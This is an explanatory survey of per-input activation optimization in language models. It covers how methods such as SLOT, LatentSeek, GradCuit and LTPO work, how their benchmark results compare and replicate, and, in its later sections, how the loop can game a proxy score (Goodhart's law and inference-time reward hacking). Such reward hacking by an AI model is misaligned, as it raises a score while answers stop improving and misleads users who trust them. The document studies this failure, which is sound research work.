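# Optimizing a language model's activations for each input at deployment: failure modes and attack surfaces

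## What it means to optimize activations for one input

Per-input optimization is a way to improve a trained language model's answers. A language model is a network with billions of numerical weights that takes in a text and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Its developers set the weights during training, and the network then normally runs the same computation on every question. In per-input optimization, a short program adjusts some of the network's intermediate results, called activations, while the network works on a question. It does this in repeated small steps meant to raise a score. The weights don't change, and the program discards the adjustment when the answer is finished. Researchers have tried this mostly on mathematics and science questions, where it often raises accuracy. It is a concern because the score only approximates what the user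 wants, and because the optimization happens after the developer has tested and released the model.

### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *GradCuit* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on five models with between 28 and 48 layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a second step transforms each vector separately. A token's activation, or hidden state, at a given layer is the vector that the layer outputs for that token. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final activation into a number for every entry in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns those numbers into probabilities.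 The program picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

*The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a path that begins and ends in words and runs through a continuous space. The individual numbers along the path, the activations, have no plain human meaning. Unlike the weights, which are the same for every text, they exist only for the text being processed.

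Each step in this chain, up to the picking of a token, is smooth arithmetic. Calculus therefore tells us how a score computed at the end would change if any number along the way changed slightly. The list of those sensitivities is the gradient. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. Per-input optimization uses the gradient with respect to an activation, or to an extra vector inserted among the activations, and moves that vector a little way uphill:

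z ← z + η ∇J(z)

Here z is the latent vector, the only variable the loop may change. J is the proxy score, a measurable substitute for the true objective (for example, answering correctly). η is the step size.

*SLOT* (2025) is close to the simplest working case. It adds one vector δ, which starts at zero, to the final activation of every token. It takes about three gradient steps on δ to improve the model's prediction of the user's prompt, then keeps δ in place while the model writes its answer. Because δ is added just before the last matrix, it shifts the odds of every vocabulary entry by a fixed amount throughout the answer, which makes its effect easy to read off. On a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the shift favored tokens such as "think" and "reasoning" and suppressed the end-of-text token most. So δ tended to lengthen answers, although it was optimized only to predict the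 prompt. Longer answers may well help with hard problems.

### Five choices that define a method

Every method of this kind settles five matters, and most disputes about safety turn on one of them.

The methods differ first in which vectors they change. *SLOT* works at the very end of the network. *Seek in the Dark* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LatentSeek, which changes the final-layer vectors for the opening stretch of the model's reasoning. GradCuit inserts a few vectors halfway through the network's layers, where every later token can attend to them.

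The optimization also needs a score, which may be the model's confidence, a rating from a separate classifier or reward model, or the model's own rating of the answer it has just written.

How the program computes the direction depends on the score. If the score is a smooth function of the activation, its gradient gives the direction. A score for a finished answer is not smooth, because the model must first choose specific words. LatentSeek and GradCuit therefore use a policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning. They generate an answer, score it, and shift z to make that answer more or less probable in proportion to the score. GradCuit scores an answer 0 if it passes the model's self-check and −1 if it fails, so its updates make failed answers less likely but are not directed toward a correct one.

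The stopping rule sets much of the optimization pressure, meaning how strongly the process selects for a high score. SLOT stops after a fixed number of steps. LatentSeek stops when the score passes a threshold or the loop reaches its cap, typically ten rounds. GradCuit stops when an answer passes the check or after ten updates. Across 30 combinations of model, benchmark and answer format, Yu and colleagues counted an average of 2.42 rounds of writing for GradCuit, including the first answer, which is written before any update. But the loop runs longest, and so applies the most pressure, on questions where the model's answers keep failing, which are presumably the ones it handles worst.

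Finally, the program discards the vector, so the next question starts from the unaltered network. The answer remains, along with anything a user or software does based on it.

Some methods, though not GradCuit, also limit how far the vector can move. *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization* (2025) starts from the model's unmodified activation and adds a term to the score for how plausible the new activation is. *LatentWeave* (2026), which makes six updates per segment of an answer, caps the size of the gradient and includes an anchoring penalty.

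### Where the idea came from

Researchers have taken gradient steps on language models' activations since at least 2019. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) wanted to control the topic and mood of text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, without retraining it. They paired GPT-2 with a small scorer, either a list of topic words or a one-layer classifier. Before each new token, they took 3 to 10 gradient steps on the model's cached keys and values, the stored activations through which a transformer consults earlier text. They wrote that, without constraints, the method quickly gives "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples" as the text drifts into low-probability regions. To prevent this, they penalized departures from GPT-2's own predictions and blended the altered and unaltered probabilities at each token.

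Using confidence as the score has a well-known precedent in image recognition. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adapts classifiers to images unlike their training data, such as those degraded by bad weather or a failing sensor. No labels are available at that point, so Tent minimizes entropy, a measure of how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. It updates under 1% of the weights, batch by batch, so it is closer to test-time training than to activation methods. On a benchmark of corrupted photographs, it reduced the error rate to 44.0%, compared with 50.2% for a leading method that trains on adversarial noise. But when a classifier trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

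The Tent paper notes that minimizing entropy on a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on the class that is already most probable. Tent avoids this by making a whole batch of images share the same adjustment, but a method that raises confidence on one question has no batch. A long answer gives some protection, because a few vectors must serve hundreds of token predictions. But those predictions all concern one question, and Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Confidence* that a model can stay highly confident throughout a wrong line of reasoning. Per-input optimization does avoid a problem that affects Tent's successors. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) notes that errors can accumulate under entropy minimization as the model adapts, whereas a vector used for only one question cannot carry its errors to the next.

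### Four practices that look similar

Choosing the best of many samples also uses a proxy score, but only to select. The model writes several answers and a scorer keeps the one it rates highest, so the result is always something the unaltered model could have written. Dathathri and colleagues compared this method with using gradient steps to change the activations. Human judges found 11% of plain GPT-2 passages on topic, 16% when a scorer picked among several samples, and 47% when gradient steps changed the activations and the model wrote once. Changing activations therefore reaches text that selection seldom finds. The advantage disappeared when the wanted text was already common. For positive or negative sentiment, selection raised success from 19% to 42% and gradient steps raised it to 40%, but gradient steps also reduced fluency from 3.5 to 2.8 on a five-point scale, while selection did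 not reduce it.

A steering vector is a fixed vector that an operator adds to the activations for every input. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to run the model on contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", take the difference between the activations, and add it at chosen layers during generation. Some steering vectors are optimized too, but only once, in advance, so a tester can examine the same vector that users will get. Other methods fall in between. Gu and colleagues, for example, optimize a set of vectors at test time but use the same set for every question in a task. Much of the safety evidence comes from steering vectors, and it applies to per-input optimization where it concerns the effects of changing activations, but much less where it depends on how the direction was chosen.

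Test-time training updates the weights on data available at the moment of use. The term is used loosely. For example, *SLOT* is called test-time training although its stored weights never change. This is somewhat defensible because, as Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Steering Works*, adding a constant vector to a layer's output is mathematically the same as changing that layer's bias, which is one of its weights. Changing a weight matrix is different because the effect varies with the activation passing through, and the change may persist from one input to the next.

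Per-input optimization keeps the weights fixed and searches for a vector that scores well on one input, whereas ordinary training searches for weights that give a low average loss over a large dataset.

### Why this counts as a new pressure

Averaging over many examples during training protects against flukes. A weight change that raises the score on one example by chance will usually do nothing, or do harm, on thousands of others, so training tends to cancel it. Optimizing activations for one input involves no other examples that could cancel the fluke, and the score alone doesn't separate it from a real improvement.

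Training produces a single set of weights, which the developer can test, attack and repair before anyone else uses it, but the vector for a particular question does not exist until somebody asks that question. Developers should still test the model and the loop together. The results are weaker evidence about the next question than a test of a fixed model would be, because each question starts a new search.

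The least familiar difference from training is that the optimizer changes the activations directly. During training, gradients pass through the activations, but only the weights are updated. The activations are always what the earlier layers compute from actual text, and the later layers learn to handle only those. Xu and colleagues assume that, for inputs the model handles stably, activations lie with high probability close to a low-dimensional region, the activation manifold. Safety training also took place on activations of this kind. A gradient step on z can move it away from this region, perhaps to a point no prompt could produce, and nothing discourages this unless a restraint is added.

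Optimizing activations for one input applies little optimization pressure compared with training, since it takes a few steps rather than many thousands. But those few steps can adjust thousands of activation values to improve one score on one question, which may be enough to cause failures. Whether it is must be tested by experiment.

### Three accounts of what goes wrong

When the loop makes an answer worse, there are three main explanations, and they call for different repairs.

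In a Goodhart failure, the proxy score keeps rising while the true objective stalls or falls. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's remark that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a failure is of this kind, more optimization steps should widen the gap between score and quality, and a more faithful score should close it.

In an adversarial failure, a small change to the activations in a chosen direction causes a large, unwanted change in behavior, much as a faint pattern of pixels can flip an image classifier's label. If a failure is adversarial, even very short moves along the computed direction should cause harm, while random moves of the same length should cause almost none.

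An off-distribution failure happens when activations no longer resemble those that ordinary inputs produce, so the later layers process them poorly. In that case, the damage should grow as activations move further from ordinary ones, random changes of the same size should do about as much damage as optimized ones, and the output should become generally incoherent.

The three can overlap, and some of the best-known observations fit more than one. Dathathri and colleagues warn of adversarial examples and low-probability regions in the same sentence. Gu and colleagues found that models answer more accurately when their confidence survives small perturbations, even among questions with similar average confidence. A loop that ends in a fragile, confident, wrong state has raised its score without reaching a right answer, and has also reached an unusually sensitive region. In steering and weight-update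 experiments by Xu and colleagues, stronger intervention increased the model's leaning toward a target concept until the effect leveled off, while coherent, on-task writing declined. They attribute the decline to activations leaving the manifold, but someone tracking only the leaning would have seen the score rise as quality fell.

Even the test with random directions is less clean than it sounds, because direction matters to the off-distribution account too. Two paths of the same length may differ in how far they take the activations from familiar ones. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares two ways of steering a model on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving the activations in a straight line gave outputs far from the model's natural ones, while following the curve of the manifold gave smooth,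 orderly transitions.

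## The main methods and what they achieve

The algorithms intervene at different places in the network and raise different scores, so some are more exposed to the three failures than others. Researchers have tested them mainly on four benchmarks: GSM8K (1,319 grade-school word problems), MATH-500 (500 harder problems), AIME (a high-school competition with 30 problems a year) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The usual baseline is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the unaltered model is told to reason step by step. Most of the models come from two open-weight families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. A label such as 7B gives the number of weights in billions.

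### Shifting the odds of every word

*SLOT* adds its vector δ to H, the final activations of the prompt's tokens, which the network computes once and stores. Multiplying by the last matrix, W, gives the logits, the raw scores that become probabilities:

logits = W(H + δ) = WH + Wδ

The term Wδ is the method's whole effect, and it is the same at every position. To choose δ, the program takes gradient steps that reduce

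L(δ) = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁…xᵢ, δ)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the prompt's own tokens. L is large when the model predicts the prompt badly. If w(v) is the row of W that belongs to token v, the downhill direction is

−∇L = Σᵢ [ w(xᵢ₊₁) − Σᵥ pᵢ(v) w(v) ]

At each position, this pulls δ toward the row of the token that came next and pushes it away from the rows of the tokens the model predicted.

The formula explains why answers get longer. The next token inside an ordinary prompt is never the end-of-text marker, so any probability the model gives the marker there counts as an error. The update therefore tends to lower the marker's logit, and the logit stays lower while the model writes its answer. Suppose the model would have stopped after a given sentence with probability 50%. Lowering the marker's logit by 1 multiplies the odds of stopping by about 0.37, which reduces the probability to 27%.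 If the same probabilities applied after every sentence, the average answer would grow from 2 sentences to 3.7.

*SLOT* interprets the rise of words such as "think" and "reasoning" as encouragement to reason more deeply. But the prompt may have caused the rise. It probably contained these words, because the experiment used an instruction template that asks for reasoning inside "think" tags. Longer answers did help in some cases. When asked how many pounds of insects ten ducks need per day, the unaltered model stated a plan, skipped the last division and answered 35. With δ, it worked through the steps and correctly answered 5.

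On GSM8K, SLOT raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 57.54% to 66.19%. Some of this gain probably comes from better formatting, since the share of answers in the required format also rose. The model tested was the base version, and the instruction-tuned version scores about 89% with plain chain-of-thought prompting, according to three later papers on other methods.

SLOT with the standard three steps raised accuracy in 29 of 36 comparisons across twelve models and three harder benchmarks, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in two. The largest gains were on AIME 2024, where each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the best result, a gain of 13.3 points, amounts to four problems. Results at this scale are noisy. With a 1.5B model and the usual step size, accuracy ranged from 23.3% to 33.3% as the number of steps varied from one to five, with no clear trend, against a baseline of 26.7%. Gains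 also varied by subject. On a Chinese exam benchmark, the older Qwen-7B gained 4.2 points in science and engineering and lost 1.2 in the humanities.

The published code stores the vector δ and computes a new one only when an external flag signals a new question. A serving program that failed to reset the flag would apply one user's δ to the next user's question.

### Moving away from a failed answer

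Unlike SLOT, which uses no answer, LatentSeek, from Li and colleagues, starts by having the model write an ordinary chain-of-thought solution. The program keeps the final-layer vectors for the opening of that solution, usually the first 10% or 20% of the tokens. The model then uses four prompts to grade whether the final answer is correct, whether the solution shows an understanding of the problem, whether the calculations hold, and whether the solution reaches a definite answer. In the standard setup, the weights are 1, 1, 2 and 2, so a definite answer counts twice as much as a correct one. The program rescales the total to between −1 and 0.

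If the grade is too low, each vector moves:

zₜ ← zₜ + η R ∇ log π(xₜ | zₜ)

R is the grade, xₜ is the token that vector zₜ produced, and π is the model's probability for that token. Because R is never positive, the update makes the tokens of the opening less likely, whereas SLOT makes the tokens of the prompt more likely. The program then picks the most probable token for each altered vector and has the model continue from those tokens and grade the new answer. Altering a vector has no effect until it changes which token is most probable. The transformer layers never process the altered vectors, only the resulting words, which can be garbled.

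The grade affects the size of the update less than the formula suggests. Li and colleagues use Adam, a standard optimizer that divides each coordinate's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so on the first update the size of the grade cancels out. An answer graded −0.9 and one graded −0.4 both move the vectors by about the step size, typically 0.03 per coordinate. Since most questions get fewer than two updates, the grade mainly determines whether the loop continues.

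Averaged over five models, LatentSeek raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.4% to 83.3% when the prompt asked for the answer in a typeset box, and from 61.6% to 77.2% when it asked for JSON, a structured data format. The gains on MATH-500 were smaller, at 3.9 points with boxed answers and 5.2 with JSON. The gains varied widely between models. Qwen2.5-14B went from 92.0% to 92.5% with boxed answers, and it averaged 0.05 updates per question, so the loop can have changed at most one answer in twenty. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 15.3% to 44.2% with JSON. For that run, Li and colleagues list a step size of 10, more than 300 times the usual value and so large that an update probably overwrites the vector rather than adjusting it. The answers were 3.8 times as long as the originals.

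Yu and colleagues designed GradCuit to fix what they see as LatentSeek's main weakness, which is that each vector gets a gradient only from the one token it produced. GradCuit appends a fixed sentence to the prompt: "Let's think about this problem and solve it step by step." It takes that sentence's activations halfway through the network and adds offsets that start at zero. Because every token of the answer can attend to these positions, the gradient for vector zᵢ is a sum over the whole answer:

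∇J = R Σₜ ∇ log π(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, z, c)

Here c is the prompt, R is the 0 or −1 from the model's self-check, and the gradients on both sides are with respect to zᵢ. The model then writes a completely new answer using the shifted vectors. With Adam and a step size of 0.001, ten updates move a coordinate by only about 0.01 at most.

GradCuit averaged 64.5% accuracy across five models, three benchmarks and two answer formats, 6.6 points above chain-of-thought prompting. The strongest competing method was self-consistency, in which the model writes five answers and the program returns the most common one. It averaged 62.1%, and LatentSeek averaged about 60.8% in the same tests. Part of GradCuit's gain comes from the added sentence. With boxed answers, the sentence alone raised average accuracy from 60.5% to 62.0%, and updating its activations raised it further to 66.6%.

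GradCuit had the best result in 23 of the 30 settings, but each result comes from a single run. In one of the hardest settings, GPQA-Diamond with Qwen3-4B, the model answered 52.5% of the questions correctly with GradCuit and 58.6% when the program simply prompted it to reconsider any rejected answer. The comparison with LatentSeek may be slightly unfair. When Yu and colleagues varied LatentSeek's step size on MATH-500 with a 3B model, accuracy ranged from 47.6% to 51.8%, and their main comparison uses the 47.6% figure.

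### Searching for confidence with random probes

LatentSeek and GradCuit must write a full answer before every update. Ye, Liang and Shan (2025), in *Thinking on the Fly*, avoid this with a method they call LTPO. They add a few placeholder tokens to the prompt, along with a note telling the model that these tokens contain compressed reasoning that might be useful. The placeholders' input vectors, H, are the adjustable variables, so they pass through every layer. In each round, the program adds random noise ε to H, runs the model once without writing any text, and computes a confidence score R. It then updates

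H ← H + η R(H + ε) ε / σ²

where σ is the size of the noise. If high-scoring probes pull harder than low-scoring ones, then over many rounds H should drift toward higher confidence. After at most 20 rounds, the model writes its answer once.

To compute its score, LTPO takes the k most probable next tokens (usually ten) at each placeholder and averages the negative logarithms of their probabilities. If ten tokens have a probability of 10% each, the score is 2.3. If one token has 99% and nine share the rest, the score is 6.1, because those nine are so improbable. But a higher score doesn't always mean greater certainty, since a model that spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens would score 11.5. The score also covers only the placeholder positions, and the program computes it before the model generates the answer.

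In practice, LTPO looks more like a random search that keeps its best result than like gradient ascent. R is always positive, so every update moves H toward the latest random probe, whether or not that probe improved on the one before. Averaging over very many probes would reveal the uphill direction, but LTPO takes about 20 in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions. With the settings listed for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the first probe shifts each coordinate by about 10, while the update that follows shifts it by about 0.006 if the score is around 6. Ye and colleagues found that keeping the best-scoring vectors from the whole run worked better than keeping the last ones.

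LTPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's average over five benchmarks from 42.4% to 48.7%. The prompt with unoptimized placeholders already reached 45.9%, so more than half of that gain needed no optimization. About 2.0 of the remaining 2.7 points come from solving three more AIME problems, because the average gives that 30-problem contest the same weight as GSM8K. The 48.7% also depends on tuning LTPO's settings separately for each benchmark; with one fixed configuration, the average was 46.8%, less than a point above the unoptimized placeholders. Outside mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 64.4% to 76.4% on questions about dates, but only from 72.6% to 73.1% on commonsense questions.

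### Using a separate judge

In the methods so far, the score comes from the same model that writes the answer. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *∇-Reasoner*, use a reward model, a separate network trained to rate answers. The model drafts a complete answer y to a question x, and the program takes gradient steps on the draft's logits to reduce

L(y) = −λ r(y | x) − log π(y | x)

The first term favors a high rating r, and λ sets its weight. The second penalizes text to which the language model itself assigns low probability. Wang and colleagues include it to guard against reward hacking, which means raising the rating without improving the answer. Because tokens are discrete, the program uses a common approximation. It feeds the networks the top-scoring token at each position but computes gradients as if it had fed them a smooth blend of tokens.

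After a set number of steps, the program draws only the first token from the altered logits. If this token differs from the draft's first token, the model generates a new continuation, and the program keeps the new token only if the reward model rates the result higher. It then moves on to the next position. ∇-Reasoner changes logits, not hidden states, so no layer of the language model receives an altered activation. The method is closely related to activation optimization but isn't an example of it.

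On MATH-500, ∇-Reasoner raised instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B from 71.2% to 80.4%. Using the reward model to pick the best of eight samples gave 77.8%, so the gradients account for 2.6 points. For the base model, ∇-Reasoner raised the score from 43.8% to 71.0%, while picking the best of eight gave 70.2%, so the gradients account for 0.8 points. Wang and colleagues write that their method leads on all benchmarks with instruction-tuned models, but on AIME 2025 they report 20.0% for ∇-Reasoner and 22.5% for a majority vote over eight samples.

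RE-Control and Pref-CTRL aim at alignment, in the sense of responses that people prefer, and not at reasoning. Both rely on a value function V, a learned network that looks at the last hidden state h and predicts how good the finished response will be. While the model writes, the program moves the state uphill:

h ← h + η ∇V(h)

V is a smooth function of h, so the program can use its gradient directly without waiting for a finished answer. But V only predicts a rating, which is itself a proxy for what people want, so the score can differ from the true objective because of errors in either the prediction or the rating.

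### The methods side by side

| Method | What changes | Score | Direction | Stopping rule | What becomes of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOT | One vector added to all final activations | Likelihood of the prompt | Gradient | Three steps as standard | Stays in place for the whole answer |
| LatentSeek | Final-layer vectors for the answer's opening | Model's own grade, from four checks | Policy gradient, one token per vector | Grade passes a threshold, or ten updates | Becomes ordinary tokens before the model continues |
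| LTPO | Placeholder vectors at the input | Confidence at the placeholders | Random probes weighted by score | Set number of rounds, at most 20 | Best-scoring vectors stay in the prompt |
| GradCuit | Vectors halfway through the layers | Model accepts or rejects its final answer | Policy gradient from every answer token | Acceptance, or ten updates | Later tokens attend to it throughout |
| ∇-Reasoner | Logits of a draft answer | Reward model plus likelihood | Gradient through both networks | Set number of steps per position | One new token, if the rating improves |
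| RE-Control | Last hidden state | Learned value function | Gradient | Number of steps set in advance | Affects the next token |

If unfamiliar activations cause the damage, as the off-distribution account holds, the most important difference between the methods is how much of the network processes an altered vector. In SLOT and LatentSeek, only the last matrix does. GradCuit's vectors pass through half of the layers and LTPO's through all of them, so these two methods should be more vulnerable to a change of similar size. The Goodhart account suggests a different order because it depends on how far each method's score can drift from correctness. SLOT's score has no direct connection to correctness, while GradCuit's is at least based on a judgment of whether the answer is right.

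### One method, three very different results

LatentSeek's best-known success is with Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, which is also the result that has held up worst. Li and colleagues reported 78.54% with boxed answers, a gain of 28 points. Ye and colleagues got 53.15% when they ran the official code to compare it with LTPO. A later table in their paper gives 49.89%, though its other LatentSeek results are unchanged. Yu and colleagues also ran LatentSeek on this model and reported different figures again.

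| Accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Boxed, unaltered | Boxed, LatentSeek | JSON, unaltered | JSON, LatentSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 50.19% | 78.54% | 69.07% | 83.70% |
| Ye and colleagues | 76.88% | 53.15% or 49.89% | not reported | 83.70% |
| Yu and colleagues | 81.7% | 82.6% | 76.6% | 78.2% |

The official code evidently works in some settings. With JSON answers, Ye and colleagues matched the original result to the second decimal. With Qwen2.5-7B, they came within about a point of it in both formats. The large gap appears only with Llama and boxed answers, and a likely cause is that the rerun left out a reward for correct formatting. Li and colleagues added this reward for that combination, according to their appendix, with a weight of 3 next to the four checks' total of 6. Without it, the score would not have rewarded the model for putting its answer where the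 program could find it. Ye and colleagues don't say which reward settings they used, so this is a guess.

Li and colleagues and Yu and colleagues measured scores of 50.19% and 81.7%, respectively, for the same unaltered model, although both used the same boxed-answer instruction and always took the most probable token. The 31-point gap can hardly reflect a difference in mathematical ability. Li and colleagues cut answers off at 1,024 tokens and Yu and colleagues at 2,048, and the programs that extract the final answer may also differ. Either way, many of the answers marked wrong in Li and colleagues' baseline were probably right, but the grading program couldn't read them. Much of the 28-point gain probably came from making them readable.

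Yu and colleagues started from a sounder baseline, and LatentSeek added 0.9 points with boxed answers and 1.6 with JSON. They replaced the four checks with their own pass-or-fail test, so this wasn't an exact replication. They were also promoting a rival method. But Hengli Li, the first author of the LatentSeek paper, also led the GradCuit project, so unfamiliarity with the code is unlikely to explain the smaller gains. For this model and benchmark, LatentSeek probably improves reasoning by closer to one or two points than 28.

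### What one question costs

SLOT adds the least computation by a wide margin. It reuses the stored activations and works only with the last matrix, and five steps lengthened total running time by 7.9%. LTPO also adds little computation, with twenty rounds taking 1.9 seconds on an AIME problem. Optimization can lengthen answers, but these were about half the usual length, so the total time fell from 63 seconds to 32.

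LatentSeek takes a lot of computation because it generates and grades a new answer for every update. Li and colleagues put its computation at roughly two and a half times that of a plain answer, but they left out the initial answer and its grading. Ye and colleagues timed it at 49 to 62 seconds per GSM8K question, compared with about 6 seconds for chain-of-thought prompting. On AIME 2024 it took around 15 minutes per problem.

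The compute figures for the other two methods, GradCuit and ∇-Reasoner, are harder to interpret. On average, GradCuit generates about half as many answers per question as self-consistency. But that count leaves out the gradient computation and the model's checks of its own answers, which can run to 8,192 tokens each. Self-consistency needs no checks. Wang and colleagues report that ∇-Reasoner needs up to 40.2% fewer model calls than sampling methods, but they count processing a whole sequence in parallel as one call, the same as generating a single token. They describe this as a measure of efficiency under ideal hardware conditions, so it doesn't show how long a user would wait.

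### How far this is from current products

The largest models in these experiments have 70 billion weights, and only SLOT was tested on models with more than 14 billion. The newest model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, dates from July 2025, so all are well over a year behind the frontier of December 2026. Most were modest open models even when they were new. GSM8K and MATH-500 are now too easy to show differences between leading models.

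Results with the stronger models in this group are only a rough guide to how frontier models would behave. GradCuit still raised Qwen3-4B's score on MATH-500 from 87.2% to 91.8%. Ye and colleagues let Qwen3-14B write up to 64,000 tokens per answer instead of 4,096, which alone raised its average on two years of AIME problems from 10% to 75%. LTPO then raised it to 80%, or three more problems out of 60. Optimization may therefore still help when a model can reason at length, but the longer limit helped far more in this test.

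None of these papers reports use in a commercial product. One practical obstacle is that commercial servers save money by processing many users' questions together, while GradCuit's experiments handled one at a time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that fitting gradient descent into an efficient serving system needs more engineering. SLOT would be much easier to adopt, because it adds one vector at the end of the network. The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no company uses these methods, because a company could run such a loop without telling anyone.

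## The case that the score is being gamed

Each method described so far raises a score that is usually higher for correct answers, such as confidence or a grade, but none can check whether an answer is true. According to the Goodhart account, the loop fails when it keeps raising the score after the score has stopped tracking correctness. This account needs no special assumptions about activations, so findings about the same problem in sampling, training and prompt writing are relevant here.

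### Four variants of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways selecting on a measure can go wrong. In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so the top-rated answer out of a hundred got its rating partly by luck. In the extremal variant, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but stops tracking it at extreme values. In the causal variant, the measure and the goal are related only because they share a cause, so raising the measure directly doesn't change the goal. In the adversarial variant, someone with different aims learns what scores well and produces that instead of pursuing the goal.

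Activation optimization closely fits the causal variant of Goodhart's law. Normally, the computation that makes a model confident in an answer also makes that answer likely to be right. A gradient step that alters an activation to raise confidence can bypass this computation, so the model becomes more confident without the answer becoming more likely to be right.

In principle, the four variants of Goodhart's law cover both rival accounts. Activations unlike any that training produced are an extreme case, and the word "adversarial" appears in both lists. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe Goodhart's law in these terms. They explain that strong optimization drives a model's outputs into regions that the scorer's training data barely covered, and the score stops tracking quality because the outputs are off-distribution.

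But in that description the scorer receives unfamiliar text, while in the off-distribution account the language model's own layers receive unfamiliar activations. The model's answers could then get worse even with a flawless scorer, and the score would fall. The two cases merge when the score is the model's own confidence, because the same network produces both the answers and the score. The match on the word "adversarial" is mostly verbal, since Manheim and Garrabrant mean an opponent with aims and a gradient step has none. If a tiny change can flip a network's behavior, the network has that weakness whatever score the loop is raising.

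If "Goodhart" names every case in which the score rises and the answer gets no better, the name only restates the observation, and no failure could count as evidence against it. Even a badly wrong score can be harmless to optimize. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a score that overstates the quality of every answer by the same amount and therefore still ranks the answers correctly.

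Only a narrower version of the account is worth testing, because it makes predictions that could turn out to be false. In this version, the failures depend on the score's particular flaws. A score that favors short answers should produce answers that are too short, and switching to a score with different flaws should produce different failures.

### A toy case

Suppose the loop moves an activation a distance s from where it started. The proxy score gains 2s and the true objective gains 2s − 0.25s².

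| Distance s | Gain in proxy score | Gain in true objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 12 | 3 |
| 8 | 16 | 0 |

The score and the true gain initially rise at the same rate, so a test that used only very small moves would find almost perfect agreement between them. The true gain peaks at s = 4 and falls to zero at s = 8, but the score keeps rising at a constant rate and so doesn't show when the true gain starts to fall. If each step covers a distance of 0.5, the best stopping point is the eighth step, where the true gain is 4. A loop capped at ten steps would end with a true gain of 3.75, and one that ran for sixteen would end with none.

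Ye and colleagues state the general rule in an appendix on the limits of their method, LTPO. A small step that raises confidence also raises the chance of a correct answer only if their gradients have a positive dot product, meaning they point less than 90 degrees apart. In the toy case, the two slopes are 2 and 2 − 0.5s, so their product is positive only while s is below 4.

In the toy case, the 0.25s² term that lowers quality could represent either errors in the score or damage to the model's computation as its activations become less typical. A curve of this shape is therefore consistent with the Goodhart account but doesn't rule out the other explanation.

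### How many times can the curve turn?

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, asked what shapes the true curve can take when a program samples several answers and a scorer picks among them. The pressure is a number θ, such as the number of samples n. They rank all the answers a model might write by score, so that each has a percentile x between 0 and 1. Let p(x; θ) be the probability density for the chosen answer to come from percentile x, and r(x) the true quality of answers there. The expected quality is

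f(θ) = ∫ r(x) p(x; θ) dx

and for picking the best of n samples, p(x; n) = n xⁿ⁻¹.

They prove that f either moves in one direction throughout or reverses direction exactly once, provided two conditions hold. First, for any two percentiles, raising θ must increase the probability of the higher one relative to the lower. Second, the rate at which log p changes with θ must be a continuous, increasing function of x. Best-of-n meets both conditions. With two samples, an answer at the 90th percentile is 1.8 times as likely to be chosen as one at the 50th, and with five samples it is 10.5 times as likely.

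The theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows four outcomes. Quality can improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. Khalaf and colleagues define only the second as inference-time reward hacking.

As printed, the theorem also allows any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too generous. Suppose the bottom half of answers by score are wrong, the next 40% are right, the next 9% are fluent mistakes, and the top 1% are right. Best-of-n then returns a right answer with probability

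(0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ) + (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

This is 63% with three samples, 29% with 25, and 95% with 300, so the curve turns twice. The result that the curve turns only once holds for best-of-n if true quality has a single peak as the score rises. Without that assumption, someone who optimizes harder until quality first drops may have found only the first of several peaks.

The proof doesn't carry over to gradient steps in general. Best-of-n changes how often each score wins, but the answers at any given score are still ones the model would have written anyway, so r(x) stays fixed as n grows. Gradient steps produce new answers, so r changes with the amount of optimization. An answer that scores at the 90th percentile after ten steps may be much worse than one that scored there with no steps. Ye and colleagues also infer that the score can fall during optimization, because LTPO's best-scoring vectors work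 better than its last ones.

### A bridge from training to gradient steps

∇-Reasoner comes with a theorem that could close part of this gap. It concerns a standard way of training language models, KL-regularized reinforcement learning. The trainer looks for a distribution over answers, ρ, that earns high ratings without moving far from the original model π:

maximize λ E[r(y)] − KL(ρ ‖ π)

The KL divergence measures how far ρ has moved from π and is zero when they are the same. The best possible ρ gives each answer y a probability proportional to π(y) exp(λ r(y)).

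Wang and colleagues prove that one could draw answers from this distribution without any training. The program would take a draft from the original model and let it drift downhill on ∇-Reasoner's loss L, which combines the rating with the text's likelihood, with random noise added all the time:

dy/dt = −∇L(y) + √2 · noise

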